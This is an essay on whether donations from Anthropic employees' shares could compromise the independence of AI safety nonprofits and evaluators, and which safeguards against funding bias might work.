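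The problem has already come up. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for managing the risks of more powerful models. The new version recommends independent reviewers and requires that they have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer reports that Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best suited to do the reviews. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares but gets half its income from people who do would seem to meet the requirement while defeating its purpose.

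One weakness in the forum author's argument is that it treats many separate donors as having a single interest. Anthropic employs thousands of people, some of whom dislike its policies and might fund its critics. The author replied that the donors needn't be unanimous, because people with the same employer, friends, advisers and stake in the share price will agree often enough. That is plausible but a guess about how they will give, and most of them haven't been able to give yet.

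### Testing the safeguards

**Many independent funders.** If 60 Anthropic employees each give the institute 1% of its budget, no single donor can threaten it. But they read the same internal messages, and a fall in the share price would hit them all at once, so for this purpose they are closer to one funder than to 60. The movement's older funders aren't fully separate either, since Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic. (Moskovitz and Tuna have since given their stake away.)

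New donors can still make a group more independent of its old ones. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, admitted in October 2025 that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", and asked others to correct its blind spots. Suppose it pays $800,000 of an institute's $1 million budget, and Anthropic's staff then add another $1 million. Coefficient's share falls from 80% to 40%, so the institute can criticise it at less risk, but the institute now depends on Anthropic's staff for half its money.

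A cap on donations from one industry limits how much an institute depends on them. If it takes at most 20% of a $2 million budget from AI company staff, it can lose all of those donations and still have $1.6 million. The drawback is that it must raise four dollars elsewhere for every dollar it accepts from them, which will be hard if most new money comes from AI.

Transformer reports that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major risk decisions, and that it has declined other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress, does accept money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees. Refusing is the safest course for a group like METR, which people consult because it is independent, but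 a malaria charity would gain almost nothing by refusing.

Transformer discloses to its readers that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so they can read its coverage of Coefficient sceptically. For a similar reason, PauseAI UK asks large donors about their financial interests in AI. Disclosure works well when readers can turn to a source without the conflict. If nine of the ten institutes that understand a problem disclose the same funder, readers will know about the bias but have only one other institute to consult. Disclosure also doesn't help a critical institute that closed because nobody funded it.

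A donor who makes an unrestricted gift can't choose the research topics, but the institute's director may still worry about next year's funding. If the institute gets $2 million a year and the donors decide each December whether to renew, a harsh report in the first year could cost it $8 million over the following four. If they hand over all $10 million at the start, the report costs it nothing until the money runs out. So making a gift irrevocable matters more than making it unconditional. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* similarly suggested giving the most sensitive groups long funding agreements with independent protection against non-renewal. An institute that receives shares should also sell them promptly, so that it doesn't stay invested in the company it is supposed to judge.

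**Giving interested parties' arguments less weight.** Nick Laing, replying to Rowe, complained that effective altruists tell each other to argue the point itself and ignore who gains from it. He cited Karnofsky's defence of the revised safety policy as an example, finding it less convincing than Karnofsky's usual work. He suggested giving somewhat less weight to the opinions of people with money or power at stake.

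In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) gives a warning about self-deception like Hubinger's. She directs it at utilitarians in particular, though people of every other creed deceive themselves too.

Laing's suggestion fits opinions better than proofs. If Karnofsky makes an argument whose steps anyone can check, his wife's shares don't make it any worse. They matter when readers have to trust his judgement or rely on facts they can't see, which is common with AI safety. The discount should also apply mainly to good news. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous, and two evaluators make different mistakes:

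| | Independent evaluator | Evaluator who depends on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a safe model safe | 90% of the time | 95% of the time |
| Calls a dangerous model safe | 20% of the time | 60% of the time |
| Chance it is right when it says "safe" | 82% | 61% |
| Chance it is right when it says "dangerous" | 89% | 89% |

The dependent evaluator's reassurance is much weaker evidence than an independent evaluator's, but in this example its warnings are just as strong. Similarly, readers have more reason to believe an Anthropic employee who admits that the company's president gave a misleading impression than a rival's employee who says the same.

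Critics have interests too. A group that campaigns for a pause raises more money when people are frightened, so readers should discount some of its warnings. Both sides can use Laing's rule, so it can't settle the debate. People who apply it too strictly will end up listening only to those who know nothing about the subject.

None of these safeguards does much about drift. The best suggestion came from Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter on Rowe's post. He advised people with new influence to explain their decisions to someone smart who has no reason to agree with them and whom they trusted before they became influential. A friend like that might notice a change that their colleagues had missed.

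### What would show that money had changed a conclusion

The forum author who feared capture predicted that, over the next five years, money from Anthropic shares would make up over 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than average, and METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic. These predictions are useful because they could turn out false. But the first measures only dependence on that money, and the other two would mainly show which groups receive money. METR's budget may also grow slowly because it turns money down, which would be a sign of its independence.

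Researchers could test whether funding changes organisations' views by comparing their recommendations before and after they accepted the money. Suppose that institutes which accepted it recommended legal limits in 40% of their reports beforehand and 25% afterwards, while similar institutes that refused it went from 40% to 38%. News about AI would affect both groups, so it couldn't easily explain why the first group's share fell by 13 percentage points more. Another explanation could be that the institutes that accepted were already becoming more favourable to Anthropic, which researchers could check by looking at reports from several earlier years.

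Researchers could get clearer evidence from an experiment. They could send 200 AI safety specialists the same description of a failed safety test, telling half that the model was Anthropic's and half that it was a rival's. If specialists who depend on Anthropic money judged the failure less serious when told the model was Anthropic's, and other specialists did not, the money would be a likely cause, though friendship with Anthropic's staff could have the same effect.

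In a single case, the best evidence of bias would be documents, such as a draft with a paragraph that was removed after a call with a donor, or a completed test that the institute never published. Unpublished tests would be easier to spot if institutes announced each test before running it. Agreeing with Anthropic is not in itself evidence of bias, because Anthropic may be right.

All these comparisons need a record of what people thought before they were paid. Many of Anthropic's employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so there are still a few months to make that record.
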